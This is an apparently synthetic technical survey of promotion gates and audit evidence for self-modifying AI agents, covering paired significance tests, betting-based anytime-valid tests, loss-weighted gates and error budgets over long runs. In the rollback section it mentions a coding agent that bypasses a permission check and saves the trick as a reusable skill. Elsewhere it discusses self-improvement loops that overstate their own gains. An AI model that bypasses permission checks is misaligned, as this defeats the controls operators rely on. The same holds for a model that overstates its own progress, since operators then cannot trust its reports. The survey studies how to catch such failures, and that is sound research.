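# Promotion Gates and Audit Evidence in Self-Modifying AI Systems

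## Self-modifying systems and the decision to keep a change

A self-modifying AI system proposes lasting changes to its own prompts, code, tools, memory or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and puts some of those changes into use. Most such systems are agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and call software tools. The prompts, rules, tools and control code around the model form its harness. Some systems rewrite only the harness, while others also retrain the model. A promotion gate is a rule, together with the process that enforces it, for deciding whether a changed version replaces the version in use. Operators who want to check those decisions later also keep an audit record of what changed, how it performed in tests and who or what approved it.

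*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces one change from failure to adoption. The agent, the small open model Gemma 4 12B, handles customer service for a simulated airline, and another language model plays the customer. The airline's policy is split across several instruction files, which the agent loads as needed. In one conversation, a customer's booking came to four bags, all free under the policy, but the agent charged the customer's card $100 for two of them. It had opened the file on changing a booking but not the file on making one, which holds the baggage allowances. The same model, acting as editor, read the log of the failure alongside the correct outcome and wrote a new instruction to open both booking files whenever a customer wants to change baggage. The instruction was written for the file that the agent opens first.

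The line will apply to every later conversation about baggage, including those that the agent already handles well. To decide whether to keep it, Zhang and colleagues ran the old files and the revised files six times each on 31 tasks, some that the agent had failed and some that it had always solved. Out of 186 conversations with each version, the agent succeeded in seven more with the revised files. The rule for keeping a revision required at least four more, so the line stayed. Up to four edits can go into one such retest, so the result is evidence for the revision as a whole and only indirectly for this line. The problem was only partly fixed by the end of that round of changes, when the agent opened the booking file in 40% of baggage conversations, up from 30%. A later edit copied the allowance formula into the file that the agent was already opening, and some conversations in which it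 didn't open the booking file then began to succeed (6 of 24).

### The promotion loop

The incumbent is the version now in use, the candidate is the changed version that might replace it, and the proposer is the part of the system that generates changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop of proposing changes and deciding whether to keep them precisely enough to execute.

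The proposer produces a change, usually from recent failures, and may try it on a few development tasks. The operator then freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, and the rule for when testing stops. If the proposer could keep adjusting the candidate as results came in, those results would not describe the version being considered for installation. Both versions then run on the same tasks. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent; otherwise the incumbent stays. The system records every attempt, including failed and interrupted ones, because someone could repeat an unrecorded attempt until it passed. The next proposal starts from whichever version is now in place.

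Wu and colleagues ran an image classifier through this loop twice. Each time, the proposer trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates and put forward the best one. The first candidate gained 11.7 percentage points on development images and 11.9 points over 25,000 draws from a separate pool, so it became the incumbent. The second candidate, trained from that incumbent, gained 0.4 points on the development images. On fresh draws from the separate pool, it got 401 right that the incumbent got wrong, and 405 wrong that the incumbent got right. The gate kept the incumbent because the evidence for the second candidate was too thin. The rejected model was not necessarily worse, and it scored 0.04 points higher than the incumbent on a final set of unused images.

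A gate can also send a change back for repair. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write lessons from experience into their own memory. In a preliminary study, these lessons often helped on tasks like the one that had prompted them but did damage on tasks that only looked similar, and the broadest lessons did the most damage. The gate therefore applies each lesson temporarily and tries it on three groups of tasks: tasks where it ought to help, look-alikes that might expose overreach, and old tasks that the agent already solves. Retesting only the task the agent originally failed would let an overbroad lesson through. If the lesson helps but fails in one identifiable kind of case, the system narrows the conditions for using it and tests it once more.

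### What can change, and how to undo it

A revision that an agent makes during a task and then discards needs no promotion gate. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish such revisions from changes that carry over into later sessions, and also from changes to the procedure that generates or admits changes. When a change that persists turns out badly, the usual remedy is rollback, or restoring an earlier version, though how well this works depends on what changed.

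Instructions are the easiest to restore. Zhang and colleagues confine every edit to a rules section in a single file, and their system removed five rules, one at a time, when there was evidence of harm. But restoring the file does not undo actions the system has already taken. The customer in the baggage case, for example, would still need a refund. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a line of text can trigger an irreversible action even if it lasts no longer than a single call to the model.

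A change to memory is harder to undo than it looks, because deleting an entry doesn't remove what the agent has already made from it. A remembered event may have gone into a search index, a summary, a shared document or a skill (a stored procedure that the agent reuses), and all of these stay active after the entry is deleted. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check once, saves the trick as a repair skill, and uses it in later work, from which a new model then learns. Deleting the first record at that point achieves little. Deleting everything derived from it might work, if anyone can trace it all, but may also remove useful abilities.

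Tool code can be reverted like other software, but reverting it doesn't undo messages it has already sent or purchases it has already made. If the operator kept a copy of the old model, restoring all its weights is simple. Removing one bad effect while keeping the rest of what the model has learned is hard, because training spreads its effects across many parameters. Any other model trained on the bad version's outputs may also have inherited the fault.

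Easy rollback is a reason to accept changes on weaker evidence, provided that somebody notices any harm in time. The gate is still necessary because, as Wu and colleagues observe, restoring an old version does not recover the resources already used or the improvements that the search might have found on another path.

### Chance, held-out tasks and two kinds of error

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. Zhang and colleagues set their simulated customer to pick its most likely wording every time and gave paired runs the same random seed, the number that is supposed to fix a program's random choices. The customer's opening sentence still differed in 59% of the pairs. Sometimes the cause is in the computer's arithmetic. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a study in which a model rewrites an agent's playbook after a failed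 problem, warns that an answer can depend on which other questions the computer processes in the same batch, so the study kept the order and the batches fixed.

This variation makes new versions look better than they are. If an agent reruns tasks it has just failed, it will succeed on some of them because part of the failure was bad luck. In the airline and retail tests of Zhang and colleagues, success on such tasks rose from 46.4% to 50.8% when the agent was rerun without changes, while success on tasks it had always solved fell from 100% to 92.9%. A gate that compared the candidate's fresh results with the incumbent's old ones would have reversed 22 of their 60 decisions. This is the reason for running both versions anew.

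Choosing changes by score can also introduce bias, because a system may adapt to the cases used to score it. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a system for robot tasks such as putting bottles in a bin. Its gate runs each version on 22 tasks with the same five seeds per task, 110 episodes in all, and passes a candidate if average success rises and no task loses more than one success out of five. After fifteen rounds, some of the apparent progress may be adaptation to those seeds, so the final evaluation uses held-out seeds, which played no part in practice. Other systems use held-out tasks for the same purpose, keeping them out of both writing and choosing changes. Such tasks can also show that gains carry over beyond the tasks used for selection. Zhang and colleagues wrote and selected rules on generated tasks and kept the official benchmark for reporting, and across eight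 accepted updates the gains on the two sets of tasks never differed by more than 2.1 points.

Because test results vary by chance, a gate can make two kinds of error. A false promotion (called a "false commit" in some papers) installs a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. A missed improvement rejects a candidate that is better. After the airline agent's revised files pass their retests, they go through another gate as a package. This gate runs the package on 200 tasks, eight times each, and computes a score out of 100 that combines average success with consistency. It is a greedy gate, meaning that it promotes the candidate if its score is higher than the incumbent's by any amount. Under the researchers' model of the noise, a package with no effect passes half the time. A package with a true gain of one point passes 81% of the time, so the gate misses about one such gain in five,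 and a package with a true loss of 1.5 points passes 10% of the time. The procedure also allows one new attempt after a package is rejected. If the new package has the same true effect as the old one, the retry reduces missed one-point gains to about 4%, but it raises the pass rate to 75% for packages with no effect and 19% for those with the 1.5-point loss.

Even useless rules can do harm because they add length, and models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows. In two rounds, the accepted rules lengthened the retail files by 69% and the airline files by 83%.

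### From proof to test results

The best-known early design for a self-modifying system tolerated no false promotions at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. A search routine then generates pairs, each a possible rewrite with an attempted proof. To trigger the rewrite, the proof has to end in a statement of this form:

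*utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is*

A system that leaves its code as it is also continues searching for rewrites. A proof that making a rewrite now is better than leaving the code alone therefore shows that it is also better than waiting for whatever the search might find later. In that sense, the change is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the utility function.

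The only drawback is missed improvements. The machine has to ignore any change whose value it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or storage. Gödel's theorem guarantees that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Schmidhuber was unworried, arguing that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. That seems too hasty, since engineers often adopt changes based on trials, without proof. The practical obstacle is that axioms for the airline agent would have to describe how a customer's next sentence depends on the agent's last one, and nobody can write them. Wu and colleagues also locate the difficulty in obtaining the model and the proof. Randomness is not itself an obstacle, because a Gödel machine can reason about probabilities.

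Judging changes by results is older than the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" let a learner modify itself and periodically undid the modifications that had not increased its rate of reward. Later systems returned to measurement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), for example, searches over changes to its own code and tests them empirically. Wu and colleagues still require justification for a change, but accept statistical evidence with a stated chance of error. They acknowledge that this establishes less than the Gödel machine's proof, since it covers one declared objective and does not compare the change with everything the search might have found later.

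Unlike a proof, test evidence is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much to require. Wu and colleagues examined this choice in a small experiment where they could compute the true value of every change. In each of 2,000 simulated runs, a program proposed 40 changes to its own settings for approximating the integrals of 36 functions. One gate promoted any candidate that was ahead across eight paired comparisons. A stricter gate tested the candidates that passed this screen on up to 1,024 further pairs. The researchers tested both gates at two levels of required answer accuracy.

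| Largest error allowed in an answer | Gate | Runs with any false promotion | Functions solved at the end | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Eight-pair screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Screen, then strict test | none seen | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Eight-pair screen | none seen | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Screen, then strict test | none seen | 61.0% | 1,021 |
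| 0.0001 | Reject everything | none | 33.3% | 0 |

The only sure way to avoid promoting a bad change is to reject every change, which leaves the program unchanged. At the looser accuracy, nine times as much testing eliminated false promotions and improved performance by less than two points. At the tighter accuracy, three times as much testing made no difference because the screen that used less testing already made no mistakes. An operator would not know beforehand which case applied.

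Tests also differ in how much computing they need. For the image classifier, each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, compared with four hours of training for the whole run. Tests that use conversations need more. Eight runs of 200 tasks come to 1,600 conversations for each version in each domain, and each additional run reduces the noise by less. In the retail tests of Zhang and colleagues, going from four runs per task to eight cut the typical noise in a score difference from 1.7 points to 1.2. Going on to twelve would cut it only to 1.0 and take 50% more conversations. The system tries nothing new during those extra conversations, so anyone who runs such a system has to decide how much slower improvement to accept in exchange for stronger evidence before a change takes effect.

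## Testing whether one change is an improvement

Suppose an incumbent and a candidate run the same 40 tasks, and each run counts as a success or a failure. The two versions get the same result on 32 tasks. On the other 8, the candidate solves 5 that the incumbent fails and fails 3 that the incumbent solves. A greedy gate would promote the candidate because it is two tasks ahead, but gates that require statistical evidence would reject it.

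Only the 8 tasks on which the two versions had different results matter here. A task that both versions solve, or that neither solves, is not evidence that either is better, so a large test can contain little evidence. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways to choose video frames for a model that answers questions about the video. In one comparison on 200 questions, two methods had different outcomes on only 35, and those split 18 to 17.

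### The greedy gate and the exact paired test

A differing task is a win if only the candidate solves it and a loss if only the incumbent does. If the change has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely, and the 8 differing tasks behave like 8 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 256 possible sequences of tosses, 93 contain five or more wins, so a greedy gate passes a change with no effect about 36% of the time.

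The exact paired test, which statisticians call McNemar's test, starts from the same coin. For *w* wins among *m* differing tasks, it computes the chance that a fair coin would give at least that many wins:

*p = [C(m, w) + C(m, w + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m*

C(m, w) is the number of ways to pick which *w* of the *m* tasks are the wins. A gate at the 5% level promotes the candidate only if *p* is below 0.05. Six wins out of 8 give *p* = 37/256, or 14.5%, which is too high. Seven give *p* = 9/256, or 3.5%, so the candidate needs at least 7 wins.

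Because wins come in whole numbers, the error rate in this example is 3.5%, below the 5% the gate allows. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* argues for a less cautious version, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. It passes more real improvements but can exceed its stated error rate. With 8 differing tasks, the choice makes no difference, because six wins would still give a mid-p value of 9%, above the 5% limit.

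The bootstrap, a common alternative, is riskier with so few differing tasks. It redraws the 40 tasks at random many times, with repeats, and counts how often the candidate's lead disappears. If a candidate has 5 wins and no losses, its lead disappears only when a redraw misses all five wins, which happens about 0.5% of the time. A fair coin gives five straight wins 3.1% of the time, so the bootstrap makes the evidence look six times stronger than it is. Small counts like this are common. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects email agents, the typical comparison on one benchmark had 18 differing items, and 20 of 114 comparisons had fewer than 10.

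### Evidence as a bet

The exact paired test requires the operator to fix the number of tasks in advance. If the gate instead computed *p* after every differing task and promoted the candidate the first time *p* fell below 0.05, a change with no effect would pass about 10% of the time within 20 differing tasks. If testing continued indefinitely, it would be certain to pass eventually. Stopping early is attractive when each task requires a long conversation or a training run. An anytime-valid test allows this because its error guarantee holds however often someone looks at the results and whenever testing stops.

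ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed such a test as a promotion gate for self-modifying agents. It treats testing as a gambling game. The gate starts with one unit of evidence and, before each differing task, stakes half of what it has on the candidate winning. A win multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. After *w* wins and *l* losses, the evidence is

*E = 1.5^w × 0.5^l*

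and the gate promotes the candidate as soon as *E* reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

Seven straight wins bring the evidence to 17.1, just short of the threshold, and an eighth brings it to 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, since nine give only 19.2 and ten give 28.8. With two losses, it needs eleven. In the 40-task example, the candidate would therefore pass only if it won all 8 differing tasks.

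| Gate | Wins needed out of 8 | Chance of passing a change with no effect | Chance of passing a change that wins 80% of differing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 36% | 94% |
| Exact paired test, 5% level | 7 | 3.5% | 50% |
| Betting test, threshold 20 | 8 | 0.4% | 17% |

The improvement in the last column is large, about 12 percentage points when 8 of 40 tasks differ, but the exact paired test still misses it half the time. The betting test detects it even less often on these 40 tasks, but it is the only one of the three that keeps its error guarantee if testing continues on new tasks. A candidate that wins 80% of differing tasks typically reaches the threshold after about 16 of them, or roughly 80 tasks in total if one in five differs.

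Stopping early is valid because the bet is fair when the change has no effect. The average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the evidence averages 1 after any number of tasks. Choosing when to stop doesn't change this average if the choice uses only results already seen. Suppose many candidates with no effect are tested, and each test ends when the evidence reaches 20 or the tasks run out. If more than one test in twenty reached 20, those tests alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever promoting such a candidate is therefore at most 5%. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the bet is unfavorable and the chance is lower still. The general result is called Ville's inequality. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) applies it in the same way, rejecting the "no effect" hypothesis when the evidence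 reaches 1/α to keep the error rate at most α.

PACE's statistical methods come from earlier work. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys a family of such tests, all of which measure evidence as a gambler's wealth. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes replacing p-values with the outcomes of bets, partly because bets suit both planned and improvised testing. However, as *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) explains, a tester may change direction midway only if each bet comes before the result and risks only the capital left from the previous bet. An operator may therefore add tasks to an inconclusive test and keep multiplying the existing evidence, but resetting the evidence to 1 after a bad start amounts to a second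 test, with its own 5% chance of error.

### Why a real improvement can lose the bet

Staking half of the evidence each time has a drawback. One loss halves the evidence, and it takes about 1.7 wins to restore it. The evidence therefore tends to grow only if the candidate gets more than 1.7 wins per loss, which means winning over about 63% of the differing tasks. In symbols, the winning share *q* must satisfy

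*q × ln 1.5 + (1 − q) × ln 0.5 > 0*

and solving for *q* gives 0.631.

A candidate that wins 60% of differing tasks is a real improvement, but after 60 wins and 40 losses its evidence would be about 0.03, and further testing would usually lower it. If the gate stakes a smaller share of its evidence, such as a fifth, the win rate needed for evidence to grow falls to just above 55%, and the 60% candidate typically reaches 20 after about 150 differing tasks. However, obvious improvements take longer to reach 20 with the smaller stake.

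Wu and colleagues had the same problem in simulations where the gate always staked a fifth. For the weaker improvements, with true gains of 0.05 and 0.10 on a scale where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the evidence did not tend to grow. They caution against attributing the missed improvements only to the gate's strict error limits, because the stake also contributed. In their experiment with numerical integration, the gate divided its starting unit equally among four stakes, from a tenth to three quarters, and added up the results. The guarantee still holds because a mixture of fair games is itself fair, but reporting only the stake that did best in hindsight would break it.

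### PACE in use

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each model solved grade-school math problems under an editable system prompt, the instructions it receives before every problem. A separate language model proposed one edit to the prompt per round. The gates tested every edit on the same 40 problems, and an audit on 120 other problems estimated whether each promoted edit had helped. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on those 120 problems stayed the same or fell.

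In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a real improvement among otherwise noisy proposals. The smallest model could not solve the problems even without that instruction, so the experiment used only the two larger models, with five runs each. The greedy gate promoted three or more changes per run, and the audit found that 42% of them were false for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE promoted only the real improvement in each run, and the audit found no false promotions. It also used about 18% fewer problem evaluations than the greedy gate because it stopped as soon as the evidence was decisive.

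These results are easier to achieve than they look. Removing the bad instruction raised accuracy by 57 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which on 40 problems means over 20 more wins than losses. Almost any sensible test would detect that, and an exact paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well in both models. Ten promotions with no errors are also compatible with an underlying false-promotion share as high as 26%. ZayxShawn argues that a fixed-size test would do worse if someone chose the wrong size. The published check varied the threshold and the number of problems, but it gives figures for the greedy gate and PACE, not for the fixed-size test.

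Final accuracy differed less between the gates than their error rates did. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three gates ended with the same gain. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the greedy gate averaged 54 points and PACE averaged 74, but the greedy gate's results varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, the greedy gate recovered all of it despite making some harmful promotions, while PACE recovered about 14 points.

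Nothing was planted in the second experiment, so no large improvement was available. The models generated text partly at random, as deployed agents usually do, which made the scores noisy. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Greedy promotions per run | Share that the audit labeled false | Accuracy change under greedy gate | PACE promotions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
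| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | none | 0.0 |

The greedy gate kept rewriting the prompt, mostly without benefit, but accuracy clearly fell only in the smallest model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the spread between runs was 7 points, more than twice the average loss. PACE averaged 0.3 promotions over three runs for each of the two smaller models, which means it promoted one edit for each model across all three runs. The reported false share is 33% in both cases, which makes sense only as an average over the three runs, so both edits were presumably false. PACE's record of no false promotions thus holds only for the experiments with a planted improvement. On a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, the greedy gate behaved much the same, and PACE promoted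 nothing unless there was a planted improvement.

All of this evidence comes from one family of small models, one proposer, and prompt edits. ZayxShawn argues that the gate would work equally well for changes to code or skills because it needs only paired successes and failures, but did not test this. The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, not to a whole run, which may test hundreds of candidates. It also does not mean that 95% of promoted changes are real improvements. If nearly all candidates are useless, false promotions can make up most of the few that pass.

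Even the guarantee for a single candidate depends on an assumption that may not hold in PACE's setup. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, object that tests of this kind require the candidate to be independent of the tasks used to judge it. When every round uses the same 40 problems, later candidates build on edits that happened to suit those problems. Such a candidate may win more often than it loses on the 40 problems without being any better elsewhere, so its wins and losses can't be treated as flips of a fair coin. ZayxShawn acknowledges the reuse but treats its effect as something to measure, which the theorem doesn't cover.

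### When losses count for more than wins

An exact paired test can pass a change that breaks many working tasks. If a candidate fixes 20 tasks that used to fail and breaks 8 that used to work, *p* is 1.8%, well below 5%. Users who relied on those 8 tasks may care more about them than about the 20 new successes.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that counts each loss, a task only the old version solves, as heavily as λ wins, tasks only the candidate solves. The candidate therefore breaks even when it wins λ/(1 + λ) of the tasks on which the two versions differ. The gate promotes it only if chance would rarely produce so many wins when the true probability of a win is at that break-even level. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary exact paired test. Setting it to 2 raises the break-even share to two thirds, and the record of 20 wins and 8 losses fails. With 8 differing tasks,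 the candidate must then win all 8 to pass, which gives a *p* of 3.9%. A separate cap limits the fraction of previously solved tasks that an edit may break, however many others it fixes.

Wang and colleagues compared this gate with the greedy gate of SkillOpt, a system that edits a document of working instructions for an agent. Both gates received the same number of edits from the same proposer, with equal token use, across four models and five sets of tasks, including mathematics, spreadsheets and office documents. Accepted edits broke a smaller share of already solved tasks under SAGE in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task set, and an equal share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on office documents, that share fell from 42.8% to zero. Final scores were higher under SAGE in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.73 points.

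Of those 8.73 points, 6.20 came from a version that compared the two agents task by task but had no significance test. This gain must have come from the extra penalty for losses, the cap, or both, because a paired gate with equal weights and no cap makes the same decisions as a greedy one: the score rises exactly when wins outnumber losses. The significance test added the remaining 2.53 points. This suggests that protecting what already works contributed more here than ruling out luck. But the published scores have no margins of error, and Wang and colleagues tuned the weight, the cap and the significance level on held-out data, while the greedy gate has nothing to tune. They also reuse one validation set throughout, so their guarantee, like PACE's, holds for one comparison at a time.

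Penalizing losses works less well for an agent whose results vary between runs. In the airline and retail tests described earlier, an unchanged agent failed about 7% of its runs on tasks it had always solved before. A 5% cap on broken tasks would often reject a harmless edit to such an agent. SAGE also requires each task to end in either success or failure. For graded scores, counting wins and losses ignores how large each one is, so a change that helps slightly on many tasks and fails badly on a few could pass.

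A simpler way to protect existing abilities is to divide the tasks into two groups and reject any edit that makes the results worse in either. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the airline agent), a model rewrites its own harness after studying its failures on one group of tasks. It never sees the other, held-out group. The gate promotes an edit if the number of successes rises in at least one group and falls in neither. An edit with 4 wins and no losses in the first group but 1 win and 3 losses in the second would pass a greedy gate but fail this one.

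The rule blocks trades of that kind well but does little to stop changes that pass by luck. If the 8 differing tasks in the example split evenly between the groups, a change with no effect passes 85 times in 256, or 33% of the time, barely less than under the greedy gate. Self-Harness reduces the noise by running each candidate twice on every task and adding up the successes, but it applies no significance test. Requiring no measured loss is a weak safeguard when the groups are small, but it is common. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such systems, defines the acceptance gate in much the same way, requiring that the changed code run and that performance on held-out tasks not fall.

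Across three models and three benchmarks, all nine final harnesses in the Self-Harness experiments scored higher than the starting harness on both groups of tasks. Some gains were far too large to be luck, as when the model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several applications. The smallest held-out gain, by the same model on software repairs, was from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts. The gate used the held-out tasks to choose edits, so the improvement on both groups partly reflects that selection. Results on a third group that played no part in promotion would be better evidence. The paper says that changes with higher stakes would need a stronger gate.

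### What a passed test certifies

When a change passes, the operator should know whether the test certified a frozen version or a training procedure that will run again, a distinction drawn by Wu and colleagues. In the image-classifier experiment described earlier, the first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, which is overwhelming evidence that this trained model was better on the pool of images used for the test. It provides little evidence about whether training at the same learning rate would help again from another random start.

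To certify the procedure, each paired observation has to consist of two fresh training runs, one under the new procedure and one under the old. In that experiment, a 20-epoch run took about 23 minutes on one graphics card, while testing a finished model took half a minute. Eight pairs of runs, the fewest that could pass the betting test, would take over six hours. The certificate would cover the average result of future runs, not every model they produce. Certifying the procedure matters most for systems that modify their own training code, because a gate that tests only the resulting model leaves the new code uncertified.

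An agent with a fixed model and a new prompt still behaves randomly after it is frozen. Testing it certifies its average success over the tasks and its own random choices, under the settings used in the test. In PACE's second experiment, the gates judged agents that chose their words partly at random, but the audit ran the same prompts with the randomness turned off. An edit that helped only with the randomness on would have counted as a false promotion, so the audit's false-promotion shares of 72–100% may be somewhat too high for the agents that the gates judged.

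The version that goes into use can also differ from every version that passed. If several edits pass in the same round of Self-Harness, the system merges them and installs the combination. Each edit has beaten the incumbent, but the published algorithm doesn't test the combination before installing it. The next round measures it only as the baseline for further edits. Two instructions that help separately may conflict when the agent has to follow both. The airline gate, by contrast, tests the accepted edits again as a package.

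A certificate also applies only to the kind of tasks used to produce it. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes and tests changes to itself overnight, using at least 64 tasks per version when it compares versions on short episodes. On the fourth night, an edit appeared to raise the number of completed tasks, though never by more than two standard errors. The agent then tested the edit on tasks it had held back, and the gain did not hold up. It withdrew the edit, saying that the edit had been fitted to the tasks used to tune it.

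## Controlling errors over a long run of changes

A gate that tests every change at the 5% level will probably promote a useless one if it tests enough of them. Suppose a system proposes 50 changes that have no effect, and the gate tests each on fresh tasks. The chance that the gate rejects all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one false promotion is about 92%.

The true figure can be lower than 92% because many tests err less often than their stated limit. Over 50 tests like the earlier example with 8 differing tasks, the chance of at least one false promotion is nearly 100% for the greedy gate, 83% for the exact paired test and 18% for the betting test. For the betting test, that chance rises when its tests run longer, and its guarantee alone limits the chance only to 92%.

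### Reusing the same tasks

These calculations assume fresh tasks for every decision, but most systems score every candidate on the same ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much this distorts a system's estimate of its own progress. In the main experiment, small Qwen models rewrote their own one-sentence instruction. Each round produced four rewrites, and a greedy gate promoted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection tasks. The experiment also measured accuracy on 600 held-out tasks.

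With 16 selection tasks, the final score on those tasks exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and the type of task. With 256 selection tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting, where the model sorted questions from bank customers, the average reported gain in 16-task runs was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

The main cause is the winner's curse: choosing the best of several noisy scores favors lucky candidates. Suppose four rewrites have no true effect and each gets a different result from the incumbent on a fifth of the tasks. Suppose also that half of the variance in their measured gains is shared, because all four are compared with the same incumbent. Under Hu and Tang's model, the top scorer will look about 8 points better than it really is when tested on 16 tasks, and about 2 points better when tested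 on 256. Real improvements were also scarce. The first rewrite of the short instruction often helped, but after that only 4–39% of rewrites were better than the incumbent.

Reusing selection tasks can also make a gate stricter, because an incumbent that won partly by luck has an inflated score on those tasks, and the next candidate has to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 tasks, promotions over an incumbent that had itself been through selection overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh tasks. This fits lock-in, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

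In these runs, the alternatives to the greedy gate that Hu and Tang tested did not produce better systems. With 16 tasks, choosing a candidate on half and confirming it on the other half left held-out accuracy 1.6 points below the greedy gate's, a difference that could be due to chance. The exact paired test did clearly worse on a question-sorting task, ending 7.4 and 12.3 points below the greedy gate for two models, because it missed most of the available improvement. Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs also did not reproduce the decline in accuracy that ZayxShawn reported for greedy gates when no large improvement was available. In their experiments, reuse reduced the accuracy of the system's reports about itself more consistently than it reduced the system's performance.

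The damage can be worse when the proposer also learns from the selection tasks. Hu and Tang drew the proposer's failure examples from a separate pool. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports a stress test in which an agent used the same 20 tasks to write changes and to choose among them. The average gain on those tasks reached 24.4 points. On 100 separate test tasks, performance was 5.1 points above its starting level after one round and 2.2 points below it after ten.

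A small audit corrects the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late incumbent on 64 tasks never used for selection. The audit took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop's own 16-task tests. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. The audit doesn't change which version is running, and if the operator chooses versions by their audit scores, those scores become biased too.

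### A budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues limit errors over a whole run with a false-promotion budget, δ, which is the largest acceptable chance of any false promotion during the run. The gate sets aside part of the budget before each test begins. One way to divide it gives test number *k* the level

*α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)] = δ × [1/k − 1/(k + 1)]*

When these levels are added up, each subtracted fraction cancels the first fraction of the next test. The first *K* tests therefore use

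*δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]*

which stays below δ however long the run lasts. The chance that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false promotion also stays below δ. This holds even if one decision influences the next, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

With a 5% budget, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth has a level of 0.05/110, or about 0.045%. The betting test's threshold is 1 divided by the level, so the threshold for the tenth test rises from 20 at a 5% level to 2,200, or from 8 straight wins to 19. An operator who knows the number of tests in advance can instead divide the budget equally among them.

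| Test number | Straight wins needed at a flat 5% level | With the shrinking levels | With 5% divided equally over 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 8 | 19 | 18 |
| 50 | 8 | 27 | 18 |

A candidate that wins 80% of differing tasks typically needs about 41 of them to pass the tenth test, compared with 16 at a flat 5% level. Failed and interrupted tests also use up the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the test count to one. Otherwise, an operator could repeat the easy first test as often as they liked by restarting.

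The budget doesn't correct for bias in a test, so Wu and colleagues also had to deal with reused test images. In their image-classifier experiment, each test drew 25,000 images at random, with repeats allowed, from a pool of 49,968. Because the candidate was frozen before the draw, this was a valid test of its accuracy on that pool, even though some images had appeared in earlier tests. Over many rounds, however, a system could learn the peculiarities of the pool, and its certified gains might not carry over to other images.

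### What the budget added in experiments

In the numerical-integration experiment described earlier, the strict test that followed the eight-pair screen used such a budget. At the looser accuracy, none of its runs had a false promotion, compared with 76.5% of runs under the screen alone. The same test at a flat 5% level also had no observed false promotions. Its final programs solved 77.68% of the functions, compared with 77.66% with the budget, and it used 2,634 paired tests per run instead of 2,848. The improvement over screening therefore came from confirming candidates on more evidence, and the budget required more tests without improving the results.

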